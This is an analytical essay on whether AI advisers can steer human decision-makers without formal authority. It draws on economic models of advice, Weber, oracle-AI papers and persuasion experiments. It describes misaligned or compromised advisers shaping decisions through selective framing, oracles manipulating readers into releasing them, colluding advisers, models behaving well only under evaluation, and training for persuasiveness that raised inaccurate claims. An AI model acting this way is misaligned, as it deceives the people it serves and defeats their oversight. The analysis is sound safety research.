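# Whether advanced AI can steer human decision-makers without holding formal authority

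## Formal authority, real authority and the argument about AI advisers

An AI adviser is an AI system that supplies information, analysis, options or recommendations but cannot itself decide or execute. As a safeguard, many organisations that use such systems require a person to make the decisions. A rule or technical restriction that reserves a class of decisions for people is an authority limit. For example, *Human-controllable AI* (2025) states that in high-risk operations, including those involving surgical robots and autonomous weapons, AI must serve only as a support tool and humans must make the final decision.

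How much such a limit protects depends on the difference between formal and real authority, which the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole set out in a 1997 model of organisations. Formal authority is the recognised right to make or veto a decision, while real authority is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds that right. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI: a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers keep final approval.

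### One decision in six stages

Suppose a duty manager at an electricity network has to decide whether to black out a city district. Alarms suggest that intruders have reached the controls of a substation, and if they have, the damage may spread. The manager is the decision-maker, the person or body that holds formal authority over the decision. An AI adviser monitors the network for her.

| Stage | In the shutdown case | Who does it |
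|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reading sensor data, access logs and staff reports, and choosing which of them reach the manager | Mostly the AI |
| Analysis | Estimating whether there is an intrusion and how far the damage would spread | The AI |
| Listing options | Isolate one substation, black out the district, or wait | The AI, though the manager may add to the list |
| Recommending | Black out the district within ten minutes | The AI |
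| Deciding | Approve, refuse or ask for more | The manager |
| Executing | Opening the circuit breakers | Staff, or software that needs the manager's approval |

The limit here reserves one of the six stages for a person, or two if staff operate the breakers by hand. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats authority as specific to an action, so an organisation may permit an actor to propose or recommend without permitting it to approve, execute or stop. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction from the user's side, between choosing an adviser to consult and authorising it to act. The distinction matters in practice because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, permission to act directly can change the speed, scope and reversibility of the consequences, and it removes an opportunity for prior review.

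Organisations differ in how much authority they give AI systems. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) compares three kinds of workplace. In healthcare, AI systems suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies, but clinicians kept the decision. "We make the final call", one of them said. In the second kind, the system made decisions that workers had to explain to customers, and in the third it directed the work itself. Only the healthcare workplaces had an authority limit in the sense used here. Software firms have begun to adopt such limits too. Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*).

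The four stages left to the AI matter because the manager's judgement depends on what they deliver. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. The manager handles only the decision-making, so if the sensing is distorted, she can reason well and still cut off the wrong district.

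In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) finds that influence begins even earlier, with how the problem is defined. A system turns need into a predicted cost, or risk into a probability, and these translations help determine which options look realistic. If the adviser in the shutdown case ranks options by expected damage to equipment, the comparison may leave out a hospital that draws its power from the district.

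Workplace rules can make the advice harder to reject. Suppose the company requires a written justification whenever the manager rejects a recommendation, but none when she accepts. The AI still has no right to decide, but rejecting its advice now takes her more work than accepting it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes the general case, in which organisational rules give a machine's outputs authority even though the machine does not hold authority as a human office-holder does.

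### Means of steering, and whose aims they serve

Persuasion is any communication, fair or unfair, meant to change a person's beliefs or actions. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing the person's reasoning, for example by deception. An adviser that cites real alarms to argue for a blackout is persuading the manager without manipulating her, but it manipulates her if it invents an extra alarm. Selective framing is steering through the choice, order and emphasis of statements, which may all be true. Without stating anything false, the adviser might list the alarms first and mention only on page nine that a maintenance crew is working in the substation.

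Automation bias is a person's tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. A manager shows this bias if she orders the blackout because the AI adviser recommends it, even though the maintenance crew has just given her contrary evidence by phone. This is true even if the adviser has made an honest mistake.

A misaligned system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It has "aims" in this sense if its outputs push consistently towards some outcome, whether or not it has an inner life. A compromised system is one whose behaviour or inputs an outsider or insider has secretly altered. In the shutdown case, intruders could feed the adviser false readings without ever touching the breakers. Even if the adviser analysed those readings faultlessly, the manager might black out the city on its advice.

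Training flaws and tampering call for different checks. A training flaw is probably in every copy of the model, so a second opinion from another copy adds little. Tampering may affect only one site or data feed, in which case an untouched copy or an independent meter can expose it. But a compromised adviser may serve an attacker who has a plan and inside knowledge of the target. Residual protection is the harm that a limit on the adviser's authority still prevents when the adviser has either fault.

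### Weber's officials

The worry predates computers. Max Weber, the German sociologist, held that a fully developed bureaucracy normally has more power than the politician it serves, because the politician is an amateur dealing with trained experts. He thought this was true whether the bureaucracy served a monarch, an elected president, a parliament or a whole people with the power to dismiss officials. In a text of May 1918, published in Polish as *Panowanie urzędników a przywództwo polityczne* (1996), he argued that actual rule in a modern state lies in everyday administration, and therefore with military and civilian officials, rather than in parliamentary speeches or the declarations of monarchs. He added that modern senior officers direct even battles from behind a desk.

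Weber argued that officials gained power over rulers by controlling information. They kept their knowledge and intentions secret where they could, and welcomed a badly informed parliament. An absolute monarch had more formal authority than any other ruler, but his position was weak because he depended on the bureaucracy alone for what he knew. A constitutional king could control his experts better because he could hear public criticism of them. When Frederick the Great decreed the abolition of serfdom, his officials ignored the decrees as an amateur's passing ideas.

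Weber also recorded how rulers fought back. They set up councils in which experts checked one another, and they asked for written submissions. Frederick William I of Prussia almost never attended his ministers' meetings, but he had considerable influence through his comments in the margins of their papers. A monarch could also replace awkward officials, since others were always waiting for promotion. Weber did not think that being indispensable gave anyone power, since slaves were indispensable to slave economies but did not rule them.

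The comparison with AI is inexact in places. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021) summarises Weber's model as one in which officials owed their posts to qualification and performance and shared a professional ethos, whereas an AI adviser has no career to lose. Several ministries might also consult copies of one model, which would weaken the rivalry between departments that gave the old rulers some of their information.

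### The oracle and the reply to it

In AI safety, the idea of an adviser without power took the form of the "oracle". Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. The appeal is that this restriction might limit the harm a highly capable system with flawed goals could do. The paper still found considerable difficulties, including psychological weaknesses in the people who consult the oracle. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI*, its cautious conclusion was that oracles are probably safer than general AI systems left free to act.

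The reply is that answers are themselves actions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) write in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even with perfect confinement, "the AI can affect the world through its answers". In their model, an oracle receives a question and picks one output from a list, and at least one output on the list eventually leads people to release the oracle. Release earns the highest possible reward, so an oracle that maximises reward picks that output. The model assumes both the motive and the ability, and Armstrong and O'Rourke call these assumptions deliberately pessimistic. It therefore shows what follows if an oracle has both, but not how likely an oracle is to have them.

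They then tried to remove the motive. Their "counterfactual oracle" earns a reward only when, with some small probability, an erasure event E hides its answer from everyone. An automated system waits to see what happens in the world and scores the hidden answer. In all other cases the oracle receives nothing and shuts down, and people read the answer afterwards. The reward is

R′ = I_E × R,

where R is the score for accuracy and I_E equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not. Because an answer that people read earns nothing, the oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers. With a suitable scoring rule its best answer to a question about a quantity F is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody sees the answer.

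This design removes the reason to manipulate readers, but a published forecast still changes the outcome it predicts, as a toy simulation shows. A small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors could read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of its original value plus 60% of the prediction, so a company due to earn 6, with a published forecast of 6, earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on predictions that investors could not read, but stayed above zero on published ones.

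Their other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", may choose only from a short list of answers that people have judged safe, such as yes and no. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking it questions where giving an answer can make that answer true. They also warn against splitting one long answer between two oracles, since the two might collude on a message that neither could send alone.

Both designs guard against an oracle persuading people to release it, which is a different danger from a bad decision about a substation. The automated system can score an answer to "will this transformer fail within the hour?" but not an answer to "what should we do?". When the choice is between a blackout and no blackout, an adviser can steer the decision with a single yes.

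Writers also disagree about whether an oracle can be free of aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that it cannot. According to the summary in the Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI*, a system that arrives at correct beliefs must select them from a great many incorrect ones, and such selection is already an optimisation process with a goal. But the argument about advisers requires a goal of changing what the reader does, which is different from a goal of selecting correct beliefs.

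### The argument, and the case against it

The argument runs as follows.

1. Decision-makers decide on the facts, analysis and options that reach them.
2. An AI adviser controls much of what reaches them.
3. They cannot check most of it in the time they have.
4. The adviser may have aims of its own, because it is misaligned, or may serve someone else's, because an attacker has compromised it.
5. So the adviser can steer decisions towards those aims, and an authority limit gives little residual protection.

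The first three premises concern power, and the fourth concerns what that power is directed toward. Without the fourth, the manager may still lose control, but through error. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. The conclusion also depends on an unstated condition, because choosing what the manager reads gives the adviser control over her decision only if it can predict how she will respond. A clumsy adviser might frighten her into calling the substation.

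The opposing argument starts from the manager's authority to make that decision. She can refuse the advice, consult other people, notice patterns over time and have the adviser switched off, even if she is less clever than it is. Because she decides, the system has to get any harmful action past her each time.

The value of being able to refuse depends on what happens when nobody acts. A doubtful approver can simply say no when inaction is safe, as when an official declines a large payment and the money stays in the account. But a manager who declines a shutdown may let damage spread, and in cases like this an adviser can do harm by recommending delay or by never raising the alarm.

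Consulting others is a modern version of Weber's council. Economists have made a related case for rival advocates, and *Behavioural feasible set* notes that competition between them keeps in check the selective information each one supplies. Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the oracle paper, has suggested building several slightly different oracles and comparing their answers. These methods work only as far as the sources are independent, because two advisers that read the same corrupted sensor will agree with each other.

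Auditors can detect misleading advice more easily when decisions are frequent. If an adviser skews a thousand payments, they can compare its record with the outcomes, but if it behaves well for years and misleads once, on a strike or a shutdown, they have almost nothing to compare. Dismissing the adviser is the last resort, and the threat stays credible only while people can do the work without it. Aviation offers some hope that people can keep that ability. The Straits Times describes how pilots learn how automation can fail and sometimes fly by hand to maintain their skills.

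Supporters of the argument can accept all these defences and still ask how often they are available. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that reviewers need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* adds that they need a chance to see objections and request further checks. Legal rules on human oversight are meant to secure some of these conditions. The disagreement is therefore largely about facts, and different kinds of evidence are relevant to different premises.

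The most direct evidence for the first premise comes from experiments that keep the facts of a case fixed, vary the advice and measure how much decisions change. Their setting is a weakness, because a volunteer has less to lose than a duty manager. To test the second premise, researchers have to observe a working organisation and trace how much of the material behind a decision came through the AI and how much came from colleagues, visits or the telephone. They can test the third by planting wrong advice and counting how often reviewers catch it, though the count will depend on the time and tools they give the reviewers.

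The fourth premise is harder to establish. Experimenters can give a system a hidden aim and see whether it steers people, which measures the damage such an aim would do but not how often systems acquire one. Case reports can show that a system has acted on an unintended aim, or that an attacker has gained access to one, but not how often either happens. Theory can show which conclusions follow from which assumptions, and legal texts establish who holds formal authority.

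Figures on how often people overrule an AI are easy to misread. A manager who rejects one recommendation in a hundred may be deferring blindly, or the AI may be right ninety-nine times in a hundred. Telling these cases apart requires an independent check of which recommendations were wrong.

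## Theory: what the final say is worth when someone else controls the information

Economists have modelled advice from interested parties since at least the early 1980s, with people rather than machines in mind. They assume that one party has the right to decide and another has the information, then work out who gets what they want. In some models the decision-maker keeps most of the benefit of her position, while in others she does no better than if she had let the adviser decide. The result depends largely on what she knows about the adviser.

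### Deferring to an agent who knows more

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a principal who must choose one of several projects, or none, and an agent who looks into them for her. Some projects would do real damage, and before anyone investigates they all look alike. The principal learns what each is worth with probability E, and the agent learns it with probability e. If she learns it, she picks her own favourite and overrules him where they differ. If only he learns it, he proposes his favourite and she accepts, because a project picked blindly could be much worse. If neither learns it, nothing happens. The agent therefore has real authority with probability

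(1 − E) × e.

Suppose E = 0.1 and e = 0.9. The principal can overrule the agent in every decision, but out of 100 decisions she makes 10 on her own knowledge, follows him in 81, and does nothing in the other 9.

Following him is reasonable on the model's assumptions. Let B be the profit from her favourite project and α the share of B that she can expect from his. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, she expects

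E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

With α = 0.5 this comes to about half of B, against a tenth of B if she ignores him. But Aghion and Tirole assume that α is greater than zero. If the agent's favourite reduced her payoff by half of B on average, following him would leave her with a loss of about 0.3B, and she would do better to refuse every proposal she could not assess herself. A misaligned adviser may harm the principal in this way without her knowing it, and it would still get its way 81 times.

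E also depends on the adviser. The principal studies the projects until learning a little more is no longer worth the effort, and in the model the value of learning more is (1 − αe)B. With α = 0.8, an adviser who improves from e = 0.5 to e = 0.9 cuts that value from 0.6B to 0.28B. A principal with a better adviser therefore sensibly learns less herself, and the adviser gains real authority both by knowing more and because she knows less. This differs from automation bias because she is making no mistake by her own standards.

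Aghion and Tirole list other factors that have the same effect: overload, urgent decisions and the splitting of oversight among several superiors. They give the example of company directors who take no interest until the annual report arrives, and by then usually have no choice but to approve it.

The agent may also prefer an ignorant superior. Suppose he has background knowledge that would make her own investigation easier. Let β be the share of his private benefit that he can expect when she picks her favourite. In the model, he gains by informing her only if β exceeds e. At e = 0.9, he keeps quiet unless her choices would give him more than nine-tenths of what his own would. His motive to keep quiet is stronger the more he knows. Weber's officials, who kept their knowledge from ministers, fit this result well.

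In Aghion and Tirole's model, human agents put in more effort when they expect to get their way, which gives a principal a reason not to interfere. This reasoning carries over badly to AI, because an AI adviser may analyse a problem just as carefully when its conclusion could be rejected. If so, a principal who holds back loses control without gaining extra effort in return.

### Advice that nobody can verify

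In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent either knows everything or admits that he knows nothing. Other models let the adviser choose what to say, and one example can illustrate them all. An officer at an electricity network approves or refuses requests to change the control software. Of every 100 requests, 30 are safe, but she cannot tell which. She treats a wrong approval and a wrong refusal as equally bad, so she approves a request only if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without an adviser, she refuses all 100 and is right 70 times.

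The officer now gets an AI adviser that knows which requests are safe but wants every one approved. Economists call its recommendations "cheap talk", because the AI loses nothing by making them and she can't verify them. If she believed them, the AI would recommend approving every request, so she can't believe them. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) notes that cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which messages carry no information, and that this is the only kind when the sender always wants the same action. The officer therefore refuses every request and is right 70 times, as before.

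Advice gets through when the two sides want similar things. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an adviser who knows a number and a receiver who must act on it. They showed that in equilibrium the adviser in effect divides the possible values into intervals and reports only which interval the number falls in. With some further assumptions, communication becomes more informative as the preferences of the two become more alike. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected part of the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.)

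The adviser's report has to be coarse, as a budget example shows. Suppose the officer must also set a repair budget, the right figure is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the adviser always wants 10 more than the right figure. If she believed exact figures, the adviser would report 10 too high, and if she subtracted 10, it would add 20. The most it can credibly tell her is whether the right figure is below or above 30. She then sets the budget at 15 or 65, the middle of each range. When the right figure is exactly 30, the adviser wants 40, which is equally far from both budgets, so it has no reason to misreport. An adviser that wanted only 2 more than the right figure could credibly report which of five ranges the figure was in, and one that wanted 25 more could tell her nothing credible.

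This is fairly good news for the decision-maker, since a biased adviser loses influence once she knows about the bias, but it may not carry over to harder decisions. *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) studies settings with many possible actions and much that is unknown, and finds an equilibrium whose outcome is exactly what the adviser would choose with full authority. The officer can easily correct a budget recommendation because she can work out which way the adviser leans and by how much. If the adviser recommends one of a thousand ways to reroute power through a damaged network, knowing that it is biased tells her little about which of the other 999 she would prefer. The paper shows only that such an equilibrium exists, but decisions about weapons and infrastructure look more like rerouting a network than setting a budget.

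The final say is worth more when the adviser's claims can be proved. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of "verifiable disclosure", in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose every safe request has a test certificate that nobody can forge, and the adviser decides whether to pass it on. The officer can refuse every request that comes without one. If she does, an adviser that wants approvals will hand over all 30 certificates, and she will decide all 100 requests correctly.

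Her veto is effective here even though she knows nothing about the software. Aghion and Tirole make a similar point in a footnote, where they note that if one of the serious projects would harm the principal, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent proves that his proposal is not the harmful one. With an AI adviser, the difficulty is getting a certificate that nobody can forge. A certificate that the adviser itself issues is only an unverified claim, and an attacker who controls the testing system can issue as many as he likes.

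### Evidence that the adviser designs

An adviser who cannot lie can still choose which tests to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and who must by law report everything he finds. He wants convictions, while the judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both believe that 30% of defendants are guilty. The investigation that wins him the most convictions points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and knows how he designed the investigation.

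The same numbers apply to the officer. Suppose her adviser sets up the safety tests, and she knows its rule is to recommend approving all 30 safe requests and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A recommended request is then 50% likely to be safe, so she approves all 60. She refuses the other 40, which she knows are unsafe. She is right about 70 of the 100 requests, 30 that she approves and 40 that she refuses.

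The adviser has raised her approvals from zero to 60, and 30 unsafe changes that she would otherwise have refused now run on the network. Her score has not changed, though, because it counts a wrongly refused request as being as bad as a wrongly approved one.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the only restriction on such an adviser is that a rational receiver's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to her belief before it. Here, 60 requests with a 50% chance of being safe and 40 with no chance average to 30%. If she approves only requests with at least a probability t of being safe, the adviser can obtain at most 30/t approvals per hundred requests. That limit is 60 when t is 50% and falls to 33, only 3 of them unsafe, when t is 90%.

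An organisation can exploit this by binding the officer to a stricter standard than she would choose. If her rules forbid approval below 90%, and the adviser responds by recommending as many requests as it can, she is right about 97 times instead of 70. The adviser has to supply better evidence because weaker evidence no longer wins approval. The judge in the prosecutor's case has no such rule and does what seems best on the evidence, so the prosecutor can get his conviction even when he leaves her undecided between convicting and acquitting.

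The adviser also has to know the officer's standard. If it mixes 30 safe and 30 unsafe requests but she requires at least 60% to be safe, she refuses them all. Robertson extended the prosecutor example to a judge who is averse to convicting the innocent, and used experimental evidence to estimate how much this aversion weakens persuasion. Part of the analysis depends on the prosecutor knowing the exact strength of that aversion. An AI adviser that has handled thousands of an officer's decisions may know her standard better than she does. An organisation could make the standard harder to learn by varying it or rotating the staff.

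### "Never worse off than without advice"

In all these versions of the example, the officer gets at least the 70 she would have had alone. She can always ignore the adviser, so if she understands it correctly, she will follow it only when doing so helps on average. This is the best theoretical argument for leaving the decision with a person, but it depends on several assumptions. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the receiver sees the rule by which the sender produces evidence, starts with the same beliefs as the sender and updates them correctly. The sender cannot distort or conceal a result once it exists, and cannot reward or punish the receiver.

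The table shows what happens to the 100 requests when some of these assumptions fail. In every row with an adviser, the adviser's goal is to get as many requests approved as possible.

| Situation | Approved | Unsafe requests among them | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The officer knows the adviser's rule | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| She knows the rule but thinks 45 in 100 requests are safe | 87 | 57 | 43 |
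| She believes the adviser is truthful | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| She believes it is truthful, and someone checks half its recommendations | 65 | 35 | 65 |
| The AI decides alone | 100 | 70 | 30 |

If the officer wrongly believes the adviser is truthful, it recommends all 100 requests and she approves them all. The result is the same as if the AI held formal authority, so her final say provides no protection. If she knows the rule, she stops 40 of the 70 unsafe requests that the AI would have approved.

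Kamenica (2019) explains that Bayesian persuasion differs from other models of communication because the sender can commit to a rule in advance. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI models fit this picture quite well, because a developer fixes a model's parameters before release and users learn its habits from past answers. But the officer may not learn the whole rule from those answers. If a model behaves well except when a request contains some rare feature, its past answers to ordinary requests won't reveal the exception. Tampering is worse, because the attacker replaces a rule that she has learned correctly with one she has never seen.

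If she knew the adviser's aim, she could ignore its advice and save her 70, as the cheap-talk case shows. But even the developers of a misaligned system may not know its aim. Even when the aims are known, disclosure helps only in part. Chung and Harbaugh tested predictions about biased experts in experiments and concluded that openness about an expert's incentives can improve communication but does not necessarily ensure unbiased advice.

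An adviser may not know how trusting its reader is. *The Economics of Advice* (2011) models this for financial advisers, whose clients differ in how well they see through a sales pitch. Suppose an AI serves many officers and must treat them alike. Trusting officers approve whatever it recommends, while sceptical officers know the rule it uses to make recommendations. If it recommends 60 requests out of 100, everyone approves those 60. If it recommends all 100, the trusting officers approve all of them and the sceptical officers approve none. Recommending everything therefore wins more approvals only if over 60% of officers are trusting. Having enough sceptical officers thus protects the trusting ones, unless the AI can tell from an officer's questions whether she is trusting.

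The officer's belief about how many requests are safe matters as much as her belief about the adviser. Suppose she thinks 45 in 100 are safe when the true figure is 30. She would still refuse everything if left alone. But the adviser can now recommend up to nine in eleven of the unsafe requests before her estimate of the chance that a recommended request is safe falls below 50%. She knows the adviser's rule and reasons correctly, yet she makes the right decision on only about 43 of 100 requests. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, analyses what persuasion can do when the two sides start from different beliefs. An AI adviser might create such a difference deliberately, since it may also have written the background report from which she took her figure of 45.

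Independent checks can repair some of this. Suppose she trusts the adviser completely, but someone else checks a share q of its recommendations and never makes a mistake. The checks stop 70q unsafe requests, so she is right

30 + 70q

times. This exceeds 70 only when q is greater than 4/7, or about 57%. If the checker catches only 80% of the unsafe requests he examines, the share rises to 5/7. If he catches fewer than 4/7 of them, she would be better off with no adviser even if he examined every one.

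If the alternative is letting the AI decide alone, every check helps, including the first, because each unsafe request the checker finds would otherwise have gone through. The calculation also leaves out what the officer learns. After a few recommendations fail the check, she ought to stop trusting the adviser, so repeated checks may be worth more than the individual errors they catch. But these benefits depend on the check being independent. If the adviser can choose or predict which recommendations the checker examines, it can keep the unsafe ones from being checked.

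Finally, the guarantee assumes that the officer can still decide as well alone as she did before. Suppose she could once recognise 20 of the 30 safe requests without help, and so was right 90 times. After years of relying on the adviser she recognises none, so on her own she would refuse everything and be right 70 times. She is still "no worse off than without advice", but only because she would now do worse without it. The duty manager, who must choose between blacking out a district and letting an intrusion spread, has no equivalent to refusing everything.

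### Competing advisers

A second adviser might check the first. Collina and colleagues asked whether a user could get the benefits of a perfectly aligned AI from several misaligned ones. In their model, each provider anticipates what the user will do and commits to a rule for how its AI will converse. The user, who knows all the rules, questions the AIs, combines what she learns and acts.

The main condition is that the user's interests lie approximately within the mix of the advisers' interests. Write u(a, y) for how well action a serves the user when the state of the world is y, and U_i(a, y) for how well it serves adviser i. There must be weights w_i, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

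w_1U_1(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c

differs from u(a, y) by no more than ε for every action and every state. No single adviser has to be close to the user.

Collina and colleagues describe a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each of which aims for good treatment but also favours a different manufacturer's drugs. Favouring one company disadvantages the others, so the biases cancel when she averages over all the companies. In the officer's case, two advisers might both care about right decisions, but one earns a bonus for each approval and the other an equal bonus for each refusal. The average of the two bonuses is the same whatever the officer decides, so ε is zero.

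The theorem is that in any equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than she would with a single perfectly aligned adviser. In equilibrium no adviser gains by changing its rule alone, even to the rule a perfectly aligned adviser would use. The equilibrium outcome is therefore at least as good for each adviser as the outcome if it switched to that rule. The same is true for any weighted average of the advisers' interests, and one such average is within ε of the user's own, so she loses at most 2ε. The argument also requires that the outcome be the same whichever adviser switched. This holds if a perfectly aligned adviser could tell her enough to identify her best action.

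The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Suppose one adviser cares only about approvals and the other only about refusals. No mix of the two resembles the officer's interest in being right, so the theorem gives her no guarantee. Yet the adviser that wants refusals has a reason to expose unsafe requests, and the one that wants approvals has a reason to prove that safe requests are safe. Collina and colleagues cite work by Ravindran and Cui showing that directly opposed advisers reveal everything under certain technical conditions. Whether people actually do better with two opposing advisers has to be tested by experiment.

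Now suppose that every adviser has the same flaw and wants only approvals. Their average aim is then the same however it is weighted, so adding more advisers does not bring it any closer to the officer's. If all of them follow the rule that yields 60 approvals, none gains by exposing the 30 unsafe requests among those 60, and she remains at 70. Another equilibrium is better for her, because if two advisers tell her everything, neither can keep her uninformed by changing its own rule. But all the advisers would prefer the first equilibrium, and none has a reason to leave it.

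Advisers that differ can still share part of a flaw. Collina and colleagues show that their condition is likely to hold if each AI's aims equal the user's plus an independent random error, since such errors average out. With two actions, two states, ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, their formula requires 254 advisers, and for the officer this guarantees at least 80 right decisions in 100. The formula is conservative, so fewer may be enough. But if the errors have a common part, averaging removes only the independent part. Copies of one model share the whole error, and models that different firms train on similar text by similar methods may share much of it.

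The paper's experiments bear only partly on this point. In one, Collina and colleagues made 100 "advisers" by rewording a single prompt and had each score 1,000 moral scenarios. The best weighted mix had about half the error of the best single adviser. But the scores that stood in for the human user came from the same language model, so the comparison would not have revealed a flaw that affected both. A second test used human film ratings. The best mix cut the error by more than 70%, but the plain average of the 100 advisers did worse than the best single adviser. Independent errors around the human ratings should have cancelled in that average, which suggests that the advisers were wrong in the same direction. In a third test, on opinion surveys, mixes of nine language models came closer to individual people's answers than any one model did.

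A separate problem is that all the advisers in the model observe the same facts. The benchmark is the best the user could do with those facts and her own. So even if competition makes every adviser honest, it does not correct errors from a corrupted sensor that they all read.

The theorem also considers only what one adviser gains by changing its rule alone. Advisers that can coordinate may do better at the user's expense, a danger that Armstrong and O'Rorke raised for pairs of oracles. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised and point out that it assumes the AIs reach equilibrium in a very complex game and the user draws the right conclusions from everything she hears. In one variant, she tests all the advisers and then uses only the best, which gives the same 2ε bound without the further condition. But the test must then predict each adviser's later behaviour, and it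 would fail to do so for a system that behaves well only under evaluation.

If competition fails, the officer effectively has one misaligned adviser again. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, studied how much a user could still gain from such an adviser. Their user guesses a string of zeros and ones and scores a point for each correct guess, while the AI wants her to guess "one" as often as possible. This is the officer's problem with many requests, with "one" standing for "safe". They prove that when the AI uses its best strategy, the user's score is at most 3/2 of what she would get without advice. If the digits are independent of each other, she gains nothing, which is why the officer stays at 70.

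The officer can gain when requests are related, because evidence about one then reveals something about others and the adviser cannot tune each recommendation separately. In a six-item case that Yachbes and Tardos constructed, the user's score rises by about a quarter, from 31 to 39 in relative terms. Their proof implies a tighter limit than 3/2 for the officer. Her right decisions and her approvals can total at most 130 per hundred requests, and the adviser can always secure at least 51 approvals, however the requests are related. An officer who knows the adviser's rule can therefore make at most 79 right decisions, compared with 100 with an honest adviser.

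## Experiments on open persuasion

Economists' models of advice usually assume that listeners draw the right conclusions from what they hear. Experiments can show how real people respond. In the simplest design, people give their opinion before and after talking with an AI that argues openly for an assigned position. Researchers then compare the change in opinion with that of a control group that had no such conversation. In other trials, the AI conceals its aim. The largest trials of open persuasion are about politics.

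### What makes an AI more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. They could stop after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. The average version of the AI moved opinion 9.4 points towards its side, and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

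Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word text by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, and that a conversation with the model moved people about 2.9 points more than the text did. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. If conversation is more persuasive, that is awkward for decision-makers, because questioning an adviser is also the obvious way to test its advice.

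Bigger models were modestly more persuasive: a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Post-training, meaning whatever a developer does to a model after its initial training, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, which Hackenburg and colleagues took to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. OpenAI had post-trained the later version differently, in ways outsiders could not observe. An organisation that updates its AI adviser may therefore get a more persuasive one without knowing it.

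The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They took 56,283 conversations in which they had measured the change of opinion, and trained a second model to predict how far a given reply would move a person. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the opinion change produced by openly available models, which had started at 7.3. One small model went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the earlier GPT-4o. Models that companies had already post-trained gained only 0.6 points. A simpler method, training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues, produced no measurable gain.

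Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and a better prompt by as much as 27%. An attacker therefore does not need the largest model to turn an AI adviser into a persuader, though post-training does require thousands of conversations with measured results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in the research, does not share such transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

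Personalisation did little to make the models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine further facts such as age and party. On average this added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues likewise found no clear gain from tailoring messages to the reader. But neither study told the AI how much evidence a particular person demands before approving something, which is the knowledge that is valuable in the economists' models.

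### Many claims, and less accurate ones

The *Science* trials also compared eight ways of instructing a model to persuade. Telling the model to present many facts and a lot of evidence worked best, moving opinion 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to fit its argument to the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction.

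Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. The later version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. Among the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all conditions in the trials, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

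Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Fact-checking rated 81% of all the claims as accurate, but for the later version of GPT-4o the share was 62% when the model was told to use information and 78% under other instructions. The same instruction lowered the share for GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive choices of model, prompt and training would move opinion 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

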